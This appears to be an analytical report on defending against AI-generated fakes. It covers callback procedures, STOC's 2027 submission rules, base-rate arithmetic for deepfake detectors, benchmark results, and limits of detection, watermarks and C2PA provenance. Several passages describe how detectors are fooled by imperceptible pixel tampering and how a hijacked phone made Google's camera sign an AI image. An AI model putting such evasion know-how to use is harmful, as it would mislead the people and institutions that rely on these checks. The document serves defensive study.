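Much hardening needs no new technology and does not go out of date with each new model. A firm can introduce a callback rule immediately, without waiting for a law. For harder cases, Bernardi and colleagues recommend that AI companies release new models in stages, to give everyone else more time.

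This answer works well for a furniture maker but less well for institutions that need legislation to change their procedures. It also doesn't cover every kind of progress in AI. If AI makes it easier to steal passwords and hijack phone lines, more attacks will defeat several checks at once, and firms will have to revise their rules after all.

### How one conference changed its rules

Theoretical computer scientists have recently shown how fast a small institution can act. Each year a committee of researchers decides which papers to accept at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, and an acceptance helps careers. For a long time, the committee could assume that people who submitted a correct proof of a difficult theorem understood it. Feige (2026) observed in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that, by August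 2026, works made almost entirely by AI and good enough for a major conference were becoming more frequent.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives three other worries about papers that involve no forgery and whose proofs may well be right: too many submissions for the committee to discuss properly, more mediocre ones from people who don't know the field's standards, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results. Other conferences had already seen submissions surge. They rose by 50% in a year at one theory conference and by 66% at another, and went from 20,000 to 60,000 at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

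The 99 members of the committee debated the problem and voted on a set of experiments for the 2027 conference. They did not try to keep AI out. Authors may use it, and so may reviewers, as long as they disclose it. The new rules instead change what a submission has to include and how many an author can make:

- No author may appear on more than five submissions.
- Authors must be human and must give their names, which reverses a move to anonymous reviewing that STOC made in 2023.
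- Every submission becomes public. This discourages half-finished drafts, and it lets reviewers use AI on the papers without breaching confidentiality.
- At least one author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be visible and prohibit AI-generated presentations, though AI may help with the slides and editing. STOC counted a paper as withdrawn if it had no video by 16 November. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A good talk can't make up for a bad paper, because authors may not use the video to correct errors or supply missing proofs, and STOC's *Call for Papers* says review is based primarily on the written submission.

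The fraudster's calculation also applies to authors, even honest ones. AI lets them produce a plausible paper with a few prompts. The video restores some of the effort, because it takes hours of work that an author can't hand over to a machine. Names and public posting put authors' reputations at stake, and the cap limits the number of attempts. These last measures work because researchers want to keep their good name in a small field, so they would do little against an anonymous caller with a cloned voice.

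The video could itself be a deepfake, but the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that faking one would be prohibitively expensive, "at least for now". He expects the rule to add useful friction but worries that it will hurt non-native English speakers and that the cap will hurt students whose advisers publish a lot. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty for a check in academic hiring that is harder to fake. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test how thoroughly the candidate understands them, perhaps in a "chalk talk" at the blackboard.

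The disclosure rule has met with more doubt. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, understands that disclosure doesn't affect a paper's chances, so authors have no reason to lie, but he can't see what the committee is meant to do with the information. Fortnow expects that in hiring, candidates will word their disclosures carefully, or misleadingly, once departments start to judge them on what they disclose. If both are right, self-disclosure is reliable mainly when it doesn't affect the decision.

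Just after the 2 November deadline, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers. The two previous conferences had drawn about 800 each, and the committee had forecast between 1,200 and 1,600. The rules did not keep submissions near their old level. Even if only one committee member read each paper, each member would have about 17 to read.

Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rules, so they may have had an effect. The committee had warned that there might be many more than 1,600. At ICLR, submissions tripled even though the conference limited each author to 20 papers and newcomers to one. The STOC count dates from two weeks before the videos were due, so it misses withdrawals that the video rule may have caused. It also doesn't measure how many authors understand what they submitted. Some evidence on that will come in June 2027, when authors with accepted papers take questions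 in Atlanta.

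## The case for combining the two, and the case for waiting

The furniture maker could buy a detector and keep its callback rule. Some people who work on bank fraud or AI safety favour this kind of mixture, in which a detector's score is one signal among several. Others would leave the rules alone until convincing fakes do more harm than they have so far.

### One layer among several

The *International AI Safety Report* favours defence-in-depth, the use of several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others still prevent harm. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the report's illustration of this as a "Swiss cheese diagram", in which every slice has holes but they rarely line up through the whole stack. For synthetic media, the Safety Report's examples include public education before an incident, software that labels fakes during it, corrections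 afterwards, and legal liability in the longer run. The report acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well such measures work against AI.

A detector is a useful addition to the stack because it fails for different reasons than a callback does. The stolen password that defeated all three office checks would not make a cloned voice harder for software to detect. A better voice generator may fool the software, but it does not give the fraudster control of the supplier's phone line.

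*The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026), an article in the American Bankers Association's journal, reports that banks typically treat voice analysis as one layer of their fraud monitoring. Banks are also looking at tools that combine it with the caller's behaviour and the details of the transaction. Goldstein and Sattar work for a fraud-detection company, so they have a reason to recommend such tools, but they concede that many voice detectors lose accuracy on ordinary phone calls, which have background noise and compressed sound.

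### What an alarm is worth

How much a detector helps depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items reaching a decision point that are in fact fake. Two other numbers describe the detector itself. Its sensitivity is the share of fakes that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of authentic items that it wrongly flags. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers into the probability that a flagged item really is fake:

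P(fake, given an alarm) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate.

In an invented example, a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. A payments company runs it on 100,000 requests, 10 of them fake. A forensic laboratory runs it on 1,000 disputed recordings, 200 of them fake.

| | Payment requests | Disputed recordings |
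|---|---|---|
| **Items** | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| **Fakes** | 10 | 200 |
| **Fakes flagged** | 9.5 on average | 190 |
| **Authentic items flagged** | about 2,000 | 16 |
| **Share of alarms that are right** | 0.47% | 92% |

The software performs equally well in both places, so an alarm always multiplies the odds of a fake by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. But the odds that a payment request is fake start at 1 to 9,999, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 210. For a disputed recording, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to about 12 to 1.

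Real base rates are hard to find. Goldstein and Sattar mention data in which about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. Even if all those calls had used a cloned voice, only about 6% of this detector's alarms would be correct.

Cutting false alarms helps more than catching a few extra fakes. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, 8.3% of its interventions are justified. If it wrongly interrupts only 0.1% of honest interactions, the figure rises to 47.4%. Stopping every attack while still wrongly interrupting 1% of honest interactions would add less than one percentage point to the 8.3%.

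Test scores can hide how much a detector's accuracy in practice depends on the base rate, the share of items that are fake. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of deepfake detectors, 79% of the images are fake by design, so a program that called every image fake would be right 79% of the time. The AUC, a common score for how well a detector ranks fakes above authentic items, doesn't change with the base rate.

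Using more detectors does not necessarily help. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a combination of image detectors with a single one and found that the combination raised false alarms 9.4 times as often. If 1% of images were fake, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the combination's.

### Where a detector belongs

These sums are an argument for using detectors where there is already some reason for suspicion. Ho and colleagues point out that limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the effective base rate. Suppose only 500 of the payments company's 100,000 requests ask for a change of bank details, and 9 of the 10 fakes are among them. Running the detector on those 500 alone would give about 18 alarms instead of 2,000, and nearly half would be correct, but the company would miss the one fake outside that group.

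However, the company could ring back all 500 requesters, which makes its need for a detector less obvious. A detector could still be useful for triggering a step beyond the callback, such as holding the payment until a manager has met the supplier. It could also help the company decide whom to ring first when there are too many requests to check in a day.

A detector seems more useful for disputed recordings, but the 20% base rate may fall. If people can dispute recordings freely, guilty people will dispute authentic ones, an example of the liar's dividend. If only 2% of disputed recordings were fake, about half the alarms would be false. Courts that want useful results from a detector therefore have a reason to require some evidence of fakery before anyone runs it.

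Sensitivity can also fall, for example when fraudsters adopt a new generator. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that even a detector with a strong AUC can become unusable if its operator raises the threshold to avoid false alarms, and cites an independent audit of public detection tools that found they missed many fakes in practice. For the laboratory's recordings, with the false positive rate still at 2%, a drop in sensitivity has these effects:

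| Sensitivity | Alarms that are right | Passed recordings that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 92% | 1.3% |
| **60%** | 88% | 9% |
| **30%** | 79% | 15% |

An alarm still deserves attention even when the detector misses most fakes, but a pass soon becomes almost useless as evidence that a recording is real. If the detector caught 30% of fakes and the laboratory initially put the chance that a recording was fake at 20%, a pass would lower that chance only to 15%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also cautions that a failure to find manipulation is not evidence of authenticity. It recommends using detection mainly to trigger closer review when no stronger record of a file's origin survives.

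### When a passing score replaces a check

A detector can even make a firm less safe if staff treat a pass as permission to skip the callback. Suppose, as before, that a fraudster can get past the callback 20% of the time, and that the detector flags 95% of cloned voices. If the clerk always rings back, and a further check stops every flagged fraud, the fraudster succeeds in 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of attempts. If the clerk rings back only after an alarm, the fraudster gets through every time the software misses the clone, and one time in five when it doesn't:

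0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24

That is 24%, worse than the 20% with a callback and no detector. If the detector's sensitivity fell to 60%, the figure would be 52%. A human impostor would succeed even more often, because there would be no AI-generated content to detect.

It is uncertain how often staff would make this mistake. The Safety Report cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. That evidence concerns AI tools in general, and research on fraud staff who use deepfake detectors is lacking. An older experiment on automated warnings, published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, gives some reason for concern. In a simulated flight task, some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They did worse at monitoring than participants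 without it because they missed events that the aid failed to point out. Some also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. A payment clerk has a similar job, watching for a rare event that software usually catches.

A firm can reduce the danger by making the callback compulsory and showing staff the alarms but not the passing scores. Staff may still come to treat the absence of an alarm as approval.

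The opposite mistake is to ignore the alarms, which is understandable if more than 99% of them are false. Ho and colleagues add that a correct warning can also come too late, after the clerk has already sent the money. They would judge a defence by how many attacks it prevents and how many honest requests it lets through. They describe an attempted deepfake fraud at Ferrari, which an employee stopped by asking the caller a question only the real executive could answer. For high-value actions, they recommend callbacks and dual authorisation alongside any detection tool. They also propose comparing four arrangements: no automated defence, analysis of the media alone, analysis of the conversation alone, and both together. Nobody has run that comparison, so the advantage of combining them rests mainly on the arithmetic.

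### Why some would wait

American federal judges have given one of the clearest arguments for waiting. Jesse Furman chairs the committee that proposes changes to the federal courts' rules of evidence. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) writes that the committee decided in May against a new rule on deepfakes, "at least for now", because courts had faced few examples. Only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with the issue. According to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, the committee also argued in 2024 that courts had coped with forged evidence for years under the existing rules.

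Supporters of waiting worry about the burden on honest people. If courts required proof that every video was authentic, each party with a genuine recording would have to pay for that proof, even if fakes were rare. The committee's working draft avoids this by requiring the challenger to produce evidence of fabrication first. Even so, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that concerns about burdens on litigators were among the obstacles to the judiciary's AI rules.

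Early rules can also fit the wrong threat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports work on resilience but acknowledges that unknown future incidents are difficult to prepare for. A bank that had trained its staff to look for unnatural blinking on video calls would have wasted its effort, since generators can now imitate such cues. The committee had a similar problem with a separate draft rule on the reliability of AI output that a party presents without an expert witness. The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters found too broad, and the committee then narrowed it to artificial intelligence. The committee is still asking whether the deepfake rule should cover all AI or only generative AI.

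Some early fears have also proved exaggerated. Kelley and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the harm to elections was subtler than people expected. An institution that waits can learn from such surprises before it commits.

This reasoning is strongest against rules written specially for AI. It is weaker against a callback, which also stops human impostors and which a firm can quickly drop if it proves a nuisance. A federal rule of evidence, by contrast, binds every federal court and is slow to repeal.

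### What waiting can miss

But harm may go unrecorded. A judge who admits a convincing fake and never finds out will report no experience of deepfakes, so a low count could mean either that fakes are rare or that they are fooling judges. The Safety Report says there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe such harms are. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

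Rules also take years to change. Purdue Global Law School calculated that even if the committee had approved its proposals in May 2026, they could not have taken effect before December 2027. In 2024 Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, told Law360 that waiting would leave courts without new tools for three to five years.

The damage from this delay depends on how fast the harm grows. If the harm doubles every year, and an institution needs one year to notice the problem and three to change its rules, the annual harm will be 2⁴ = 16 times its starting level when the new rules take effect. If the harm stays level, the same four years do much less damage, and the institution may write a better rule. Nobody has good enough figures to know which case applies to the courts. If attackers do gain the advantage first, as the specialists in Kelley and colleagues' workshops expected, the early years are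 the worst time to wait.

Furman's committee is trying to shorten the delay by preparing a rule to hold in reserve. That saves drafting time, but the draft would still have to go out for public comment. The committee had already spent six meetings on a possible amendment before its May session (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). It then postponed the question of whether the rule was necessary until an autumn meeting with technical experts. By November, Law360 described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

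Canada has taken a middle course. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the council's published guidance on how judges should apply existing law to possible deepfakes. The guidance isn't binding, so the council can revise it more easily than a formal rule. It advises judges not to accept a claim that evidence is fake merely because the technology to fake it exists, but also not to dismiss the claim without considering it.

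People who prefer to wait also need a way to know when to stop waiting. Furman doesn't say how many cases would be enough. Ho and colleagues ask for incident reports that record what the caller requested, when the victim acted and whether anyone intervened. Such reports would miss victims who never learn they were deceived, but they would give institutions better evidence than a count of the deepfakes that judges have noticed.

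## Can detectors keep pace with generators?

Detectors learn from existing fakes, so fakes from each new generator may get past them. Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating real from fake scores 1. Tests published in 2026 produced AUCs from below 0.2 to 0.98, depending on the detector, the generator and any changes to the file before testing.

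### Tests on new video

The newest test, *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), combines 10,800 AI-generated clips of invented politicians with 2,632 real political clips from sources such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin. The fake clips came from eight openly available models, chosen because their output carries no watermark. Published detectors trained on a general collection of AI video scored between 0.448 and 0.781. Their thresholds were meant to flag 5% of real clips, but they wrongly flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political footage.

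Shykula and colleagues, who tested viewers on generated video, also ran nine detectors on their clips. The collection has 2,420 fakes from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, along with 271 real clips, all showing one person speaking. The best detector scored 0.697 and the worst 0.440. On an older collection of swapped and animated faces, the same nine had scored between 0.756 and 0.943. All of them were trained on a 2019 dataset in which only the faces are fake, whereas the new generators produce the whole scene. The test therefore measures how well detectors trained on old data work on newer fakes, and a detector trained on newer data might do much better.

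Newer fakes are harder for people too. The same viewers caught 74.5% of the fakes in the older collection but only 52.6% of the new ones, and did about equally well on the real clips in both. They did worst on clips that an open model, LTX 2.3, made by animating a single frame from a real video. They caught 25.2% of these, hardly more than the 24.0% of real clips that they wrongly called fake. Three of the detectors scored between 0.795 and 0.838 on the same clips, so software can pick up traces that people miss, even when its training is out of date. The viewers were volunteers, mostly students, who watched five seconds of silent video, and they might have done better with sound.

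The results are worse for footage of wars, disasters and other public events. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, took 1,830 real clips and gave nine generators the first frame and a written description of each. This imitates someone who turns a genuine news photo into a false video. They tested 19 detectors on the 16,056 resulting fakes.

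Seven of the 19 detectors were conventional classifiers. In earlier tests their AUCs had ranged from 0.676 to 0.986, but here their average fell to between 0.439 and 0.573, depending on the generator. With thresholds that flagged 5% of the real clips, they caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, while flagging clips at random would have caught 5%. Ten were general-purpose AI models that accept video as well as text. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a balanced accuracy of about 63%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real clips passed, so guessing gives 50%. The last two were models trained specifically to detect AI video, and their results depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the clips.

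Liang and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge the clips. The participants correctly identified fakes 60.3% of the time, but only 40.7% of the time when the fakes came from Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator. They also mistook real clips for generated ones 22.8% of the time. There were 633 fakes that fooled all five people who judged them. Gemini detected 34% of those, compared with 50% of fakes from the same mix of generators. A chatbot asked for a second opinion therefore tends to fail on the same videos as the editor who asks it.

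### Why scores fall outside the laboratory

Much of the drop comes from testing detectors on generators they weren't trained on. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on a small set of clips from one new open model, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on clips from other generators.

| Generator | AUC with 2019 training data | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok Imagine 1.0** | 0.665 | 0.968 |
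| **Veo 3.1** | 0.766 | 0.956 |
| **Wan 2.6** | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| **Kling 3.0** | 0.710 | 0.699 |

The gains on the first three are large, given that the detector had never trained on their clips. But it did not improve on Kling, and retraining it on LTX 2.3 instead lowered its average across all the generators from 0.760 to 0.723. Training on recent examples can help, but it is hard to predict which examples will improve detection of the next generator's clips.

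Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* They used general-purpose AI models to turn each item into a list of numbers, then used those numbers to measure how far each generator's output was from real material and from the fakes in the training set. Generators tended to be easy to detect if their output was closer to the training fakes and hard to detect if it was closer to real material. A test with dozens of new generators can therefore still be easy if most of them resemble the old ones.

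Detection also depends on what happens to a file after someone makes it. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, collected 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which records political deepfakes, and real items that people had called deepfakes, on social media since 2018. The best detector from a university or government scored 0.748 on the images and 0.737 on the videos. Most of the images had low resolution, probably because social networks shrink uploads. The real images also differed from those in laboratory datasets, which often come from celebrity portraits and other high-quality photos. A detector whose authentic training examples are all sharp portraits may also misclassify blurry authentic faces.

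Liang and colleagues imitated reposting by re-encoding the clips, halving their width and height, reducing them to eight frames a second and adding a news badge. The specially trained models caught 46.0% of the fakes before any of these changes, 29.9% after re-encoding and 1.4% after all four. Adding only the badge to the re-encoded clips cut the figure to 14.0%, although the scene behind it was the same. Eight frames a second is choppier than most online video, so ordinary reposting may reduce detection less than the full test did. The loss from re-encoding alone is more worrying, because platforms routinely re-encode video.

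Some detectors do well in tests by using clues that have little to do with fakery. Two versions of the Skyra model achieved balanced accuracies of 72.0% and 74.5% on the 633 fakes that had fooled everyone and the matching real clips. Its developers' instructions label each frame with its time in the video. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers, balanced accuracy fell to 53.7% for both versions. Both had apparently relied more on the timing of the frames than on the pictures.

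Pagon and colleagues looked for this problem in the benchmarks. They took general-purpose AI models for video, images or speech, left them unchanged, and trained only a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal values. If such a simple method nearly matches a specialised detector, a high score on the benchmark is poor evidence that the detector has learned anything specific to forgery.

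The simple method nearly matched them. On a benchmark with 31 video generators, it scored 0.885, against 0.898 for the best specialised detector, even though it was trained on fakes from only one generator. On swapped and animated faces, it scored 0.797, against 0.830. These figures slightly overstate the simple method's performance, because the researchers tried it on every layer of the underlying model and reported the best result. They conclude that high scores on the benchmarks largely reflect a general grasp of video, images or speech. More hopefully, the result could also mean that general-purpose models already contain much of what a good detector needs.

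Finally, whoever uploads a clip can tamper with it to mislead detectors. Cakiroglu and colleagues changed the brightness values of pixels by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a viewer to notice. This hid nearly every fake from the detectors that had no protection against tampering. Changes of the same size also made four detectors flag nearly every real clip as fake. A politician could use such a result to support a false claim that an authentic recording is fake. One attack needed only the detector's scores, so a public checking tool that displays exact scores gives attackers some help.

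### Where detectors are gaining

Detectors built on large pretrained models have performed well on damaged images. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 337 participants. The organisers blurred, compressed and otherwise damaged pictures of faces, and the final tests included types of damage and forgery methods that were absent from the training images they supplied. The winning team scored 0.917 on 1,000 images that no participant had seen. It built its detector on DINOv3, a large general-purpose image model. The other leading teams also used large pretrained models, often several at once, and trained them on damaged images.

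The other results were less even. The team that led the public round with 0.923 dropped to 0.869 on the unseen images, and the seventh-placed team scored 0.762. The fakes were all face swaps or reanimated faces, so the competition didn't test detectors on fully generated pictures.

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion competition that used 42 generators and kept most of the strongest ones out of the organisers' training set. One team, from the payments company Ant International, found that larger models and higher resolutions consistently worked better. Its final system processes 2.21 images a second on one data-centre chip, or about 190,000 a day. A platform with 100 million uploads a day would need more than 500 of these chips, which a large company could afford, while a newsroom could manage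 with one.

Training can also give some protection against tampering. In the account by Cakiroglu and colleagues, a flagged fake stays flagged as long as

margin ≥ reach

where the margin is how far the clip's score lies above the detector's threshold, and the reach is how far an attacker can move the score with changes of a given size. The reach grows almost in proportion to the size of the changes, so a determined attacker can still win, but only by altering the picture more. The team built a detector called Tau-Anchor on a model that had already trained on tampered images. They trained it further on tampered clips, both real and fake, and pushed up the scores of the fakes closest to the threshold.

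Tau-Anchor scored 0.941 on the political clips. After changes of up to two brightness steps, it still flagged 66.8% of the fakes, compared with 28.9% for the best published detector. Its false alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. This is progress, but the team was testing its own detector, which still missed a third of the altered fakes.

Paid services also do better than most free tools. *VendorBench-100* compared five paid services, seven general AI models and 24 free detectors on the same 100 images. The median AUC was 0.900 for the paid services, 0.632 for the general models and 0.566 for the free detectors. The best service, Neural Defend, scored 0.979. The best free detector, DRCT, scored 0.866, higher than any general model's score.

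However, customers use a detector at a particular threshold. At the benchmark's standard threshold of 0.5, Hive AI's service flagged only 30% of the fakes, despite an AUC of 0.900. Neural Defend flagged 99% of the fakes but also three of the 21 real photos, or one in seven. *VendorBench-100* names it as one of two systems that a user could plausibly trust without human review, which seems generous given that error rate. Twenty-one real photos are also too few to measure a false positive rate precisely. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a true rate as high as 13%, which would produce many false alarms where fakes are rare.

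Lin and colleagues also found that paid tools generally beat free ones on political deepfakes, though every tool struggled. An older study, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), tested detectors on material that had circulated online during 2024. One open video detector fell from an AUC of 0.87 in its original publication to 0.50, and no commercial product reached 90% accuracy. But open detectors came close to the commercial ones after the researchers retrained them on part of the collection. Commercial tools may therefore do better mainly because they have better training data, which would fit the gains Shykula and colleagues got from retraining.

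Keeping pace with generators, if it is possible, depends on someone continually collecting new fakes and updating the detector. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* describes such a service. Its published scores come from testing a dated copy of the system on public benchmarks, and the paper cautions that they do not directly estimate accuracy in use. There is still no good public evidence that constant updating works.

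There is less recent evidence on cloned voices, which matter most to the furniture maker's clerk. Pagon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on synthetic speech from a 2019 collection and tested it on a newer collection from 84 English speech generators. It recognised an average of 88.8% of the synthetic clips, which is impressive for such old training data. The rate ranged from 100% for several generators to 39.2% for the commercial service Deepgram. A fraudster can choose the generator, so the worst figure matters more than the average. The test included no real speech from the newer collection, so it can't show how many honest callers the classifier would flag.

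### Is there a ceiling?

Better training can't help a detector if fakes become identical to real material. In 2023 Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues at the University of Maryland worked out how close the two can get before detection fails. They wrote about text, but the mathematics applies to any medium.

Their result uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine output. TV is the largest difference that any flagging rule can achieve between the share of machine items it flags and the share of human items it flags. It is 0 if the two kinds of output are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts can catch at most 25% of machine texts.

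The AUC gets its name from a graph. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the false positive rate, with both running from 0 to 1. The best possible curve starts at a height of TV, rises in step with the false positive rate and stays flat once it reaches 1. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

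If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. No future detector could beat that on single items, however much data its developers had.

The retraining experiment shows that the best detector's score of 0.697 on the clips from Shykula and colleagues was not such a limit. The retrained detector scored 0.968 on Grok Imagine, which is possible only if the distance between the real and generated clips was at least about 0.75. Part of that distance may come from incidental differences between the two sets of clips. Even so, plenty of detectable differences remained, and the older detectors missed them because of their training.

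Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, also at Maryland, replied in 2023 that a detector often has more than one sample to work with. Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 60% of a machine's sentences and 40% of a person's. The distance for one sentence is 0.2, and a detector that uses only this habit has an AUC of 0.60. Counting the habit across 25 independent sentences raises the AUC to about 0.93, and using 50 sentences raises it to 0.98. As long as the distance isn't zero, enough samples will separate machine text from human text almost perfectly.

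The number of samples required grows quickly as the distance shrinks, roughly with 1/TV². If the habit appeared in 51% of the machine's sentences and 49% of the person's, reaching an AUC of 0.98 would take about 5,000 sentences. The samples must also be independent and come from the same source. A platform investigating a network of fake accounts may have thousands of posts to compare, but a clerk has one call or one short email. A video has many frames, but neighbouring frames are so alike that each adds little information. Chakraborty and colleagues' answer is therefore convincing for campaigns but weak for a single message.

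Watermarks avoid the problem of vanishing differences, because the generator adds a difference on purpose. They have a theoretical limit of their own. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

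- The attacker can judge whether an altered version is still as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good version to almost any other.

Under these conditions, repeated changes eventually produce content of the same quality that no longer depends on the original and so no longer carries its watermark. The proof holds even if the attacker has neither the secret key nor access to the detector.

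The second assumption is easier to doubt. When only a few answers are good, small changes may not lead from one to another, but so few options also leave little room for a watermark. The first assumption becomes more realistic as AI models get better at judging quality. The proof doesn't establish how much work it takes to remove a watermark in practice, and it doesn't rule out weaker watermarks that survive cropping, compression and light editing.

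### What catching up would look like

Comparing scores across the published tests doesn't give a reliable trend, because each test uses different clips and detectors. The best academic video score was 0.737 in October 2025 and the best published detector scored 0.781 in November 2026, but this doesn't mean detectors improved by 0.044.

A better test would freeze a detector and try it on every major generator released over the following year, using copies downloaded from real platforms. It would fix the false positive rate at, say, 1% and report the share of fakes caught for each generator. Testers would also measure how long detector developers took to reverse any drop in that share after each release. Detectors would be catching up if the drops became smaller or the recovery faster from year to year. Independent testers would also need to tamper with both fake and real items, since a detector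 that resists one kind of attack may fail against the other.

Even that would answer only one of the two questions Ho and colleagues separate: whether a benchmark score carries over to the media people meet in practice, and whether recognising synthetic media prevents deception.

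## Does proof of identity or origin escape the same contest?

Under many hardened procedures, staff check who signed a message instead of judging whether it looks real. If the timber supplier signed every change of bank details with a cryptographic key, the clerk's software could check the signature, and it wouldn't matter how convincing a caller sounded. Supporters argue that this ends the arms race, since AI that imitates people better is no better at forging signatures. That is true of the signature itself, but an institution still has to decide who gets a key, and people can lose, lend or sell one.

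### How a signature works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file, software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file.

RSA, one of the oldest schemes, is easy to follow with tiny numbers. The supplier picks two primes, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, along with the number 3. From the two primes, it also works out a private number, 27. If the hash of the supplier's message is 2, the signature is

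2²⁷ mod 55 = 18

where "mod 55" means the remainder after dividing by 55. The clerk's software needs only the published numbers to check it:

18³ mod 55 = 2

The result matches the hash. If a fraudster changes the account number, the hash changes too, perhaps to 9, and the check fails. To sign a new message, the fraudster needs the private number, and finding it means splitting 55 into its primes. That is easy with 55, but real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split those.

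Training a voice generator on more speech does not help anyone obtain the private key used for signing. A mathematical advance, by people or AI, could weaken a signature scheme and force engineers to replace it. That risk is real, but it does not depend on how realistic fakes become.

The clerk also needs to know whose key it is. The clerk usually learns this from a certificate, a statement, signed by a trusted organisation, that the key belongs to the supplier. The clerk then relies on how carefully that organisation checked.

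### From camera to viewer

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A record builds up in stages:

1. The camera computes a hash of the new photo and signs it, together with details such as the time and the device. The private key stays in a protected chip.
2. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry describing the changes and linking to the earlier record.
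3. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the certificates' issuers on a list of trusted organisations.

The check has no false positive rate like a detector's, because the record is either valid or not. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* lists Leica, Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google's Pixel 10 phone as adopters. Sony opened its verification service to individual photographers in December 2026, according to Pageau's *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (2026). The service covers photos but not video.

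Screenshots drop provenance records and few social networks display them, so a missing record is weak evidence of fakery.

A valid record can also be false. In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture with a valid signature from Google's Pixel camera app, which held the highest security rating C2PA then defined. YouTube labelled one of his fake videos as captured with a camera until Google apparently removed the label. Buchanan (2026) explains in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that the private key never left its chip, but that someone who has taken control of the phone can have the chip sign any file. He adds that governments and phone-forensics companies can stockpile ways to take control of phones, and a newsroom might particularly want protection from forgeries by governments.

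Apple's Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, is designed to close this gap without C2PA. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes how the image sensor holds its own key and signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can alter it. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and timestamps establish the earliest and latest times the user could have taken the photo. If the user wants to share proof, the phone sends this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the result. Gregory, who has campaigned for such features for over a decade and whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers Reference Image the most reliable method so far.

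Even this design includes a detector, an AI model that scores how much the raw data looks like the output of an Apple sensor. Apple keeps the model's workings secret. If a sensor's photos drift too far from what it should produce, Apple can revoke all the photos from that sensor. The design makes forgery much harder, but part of its defence is still probabilistic.

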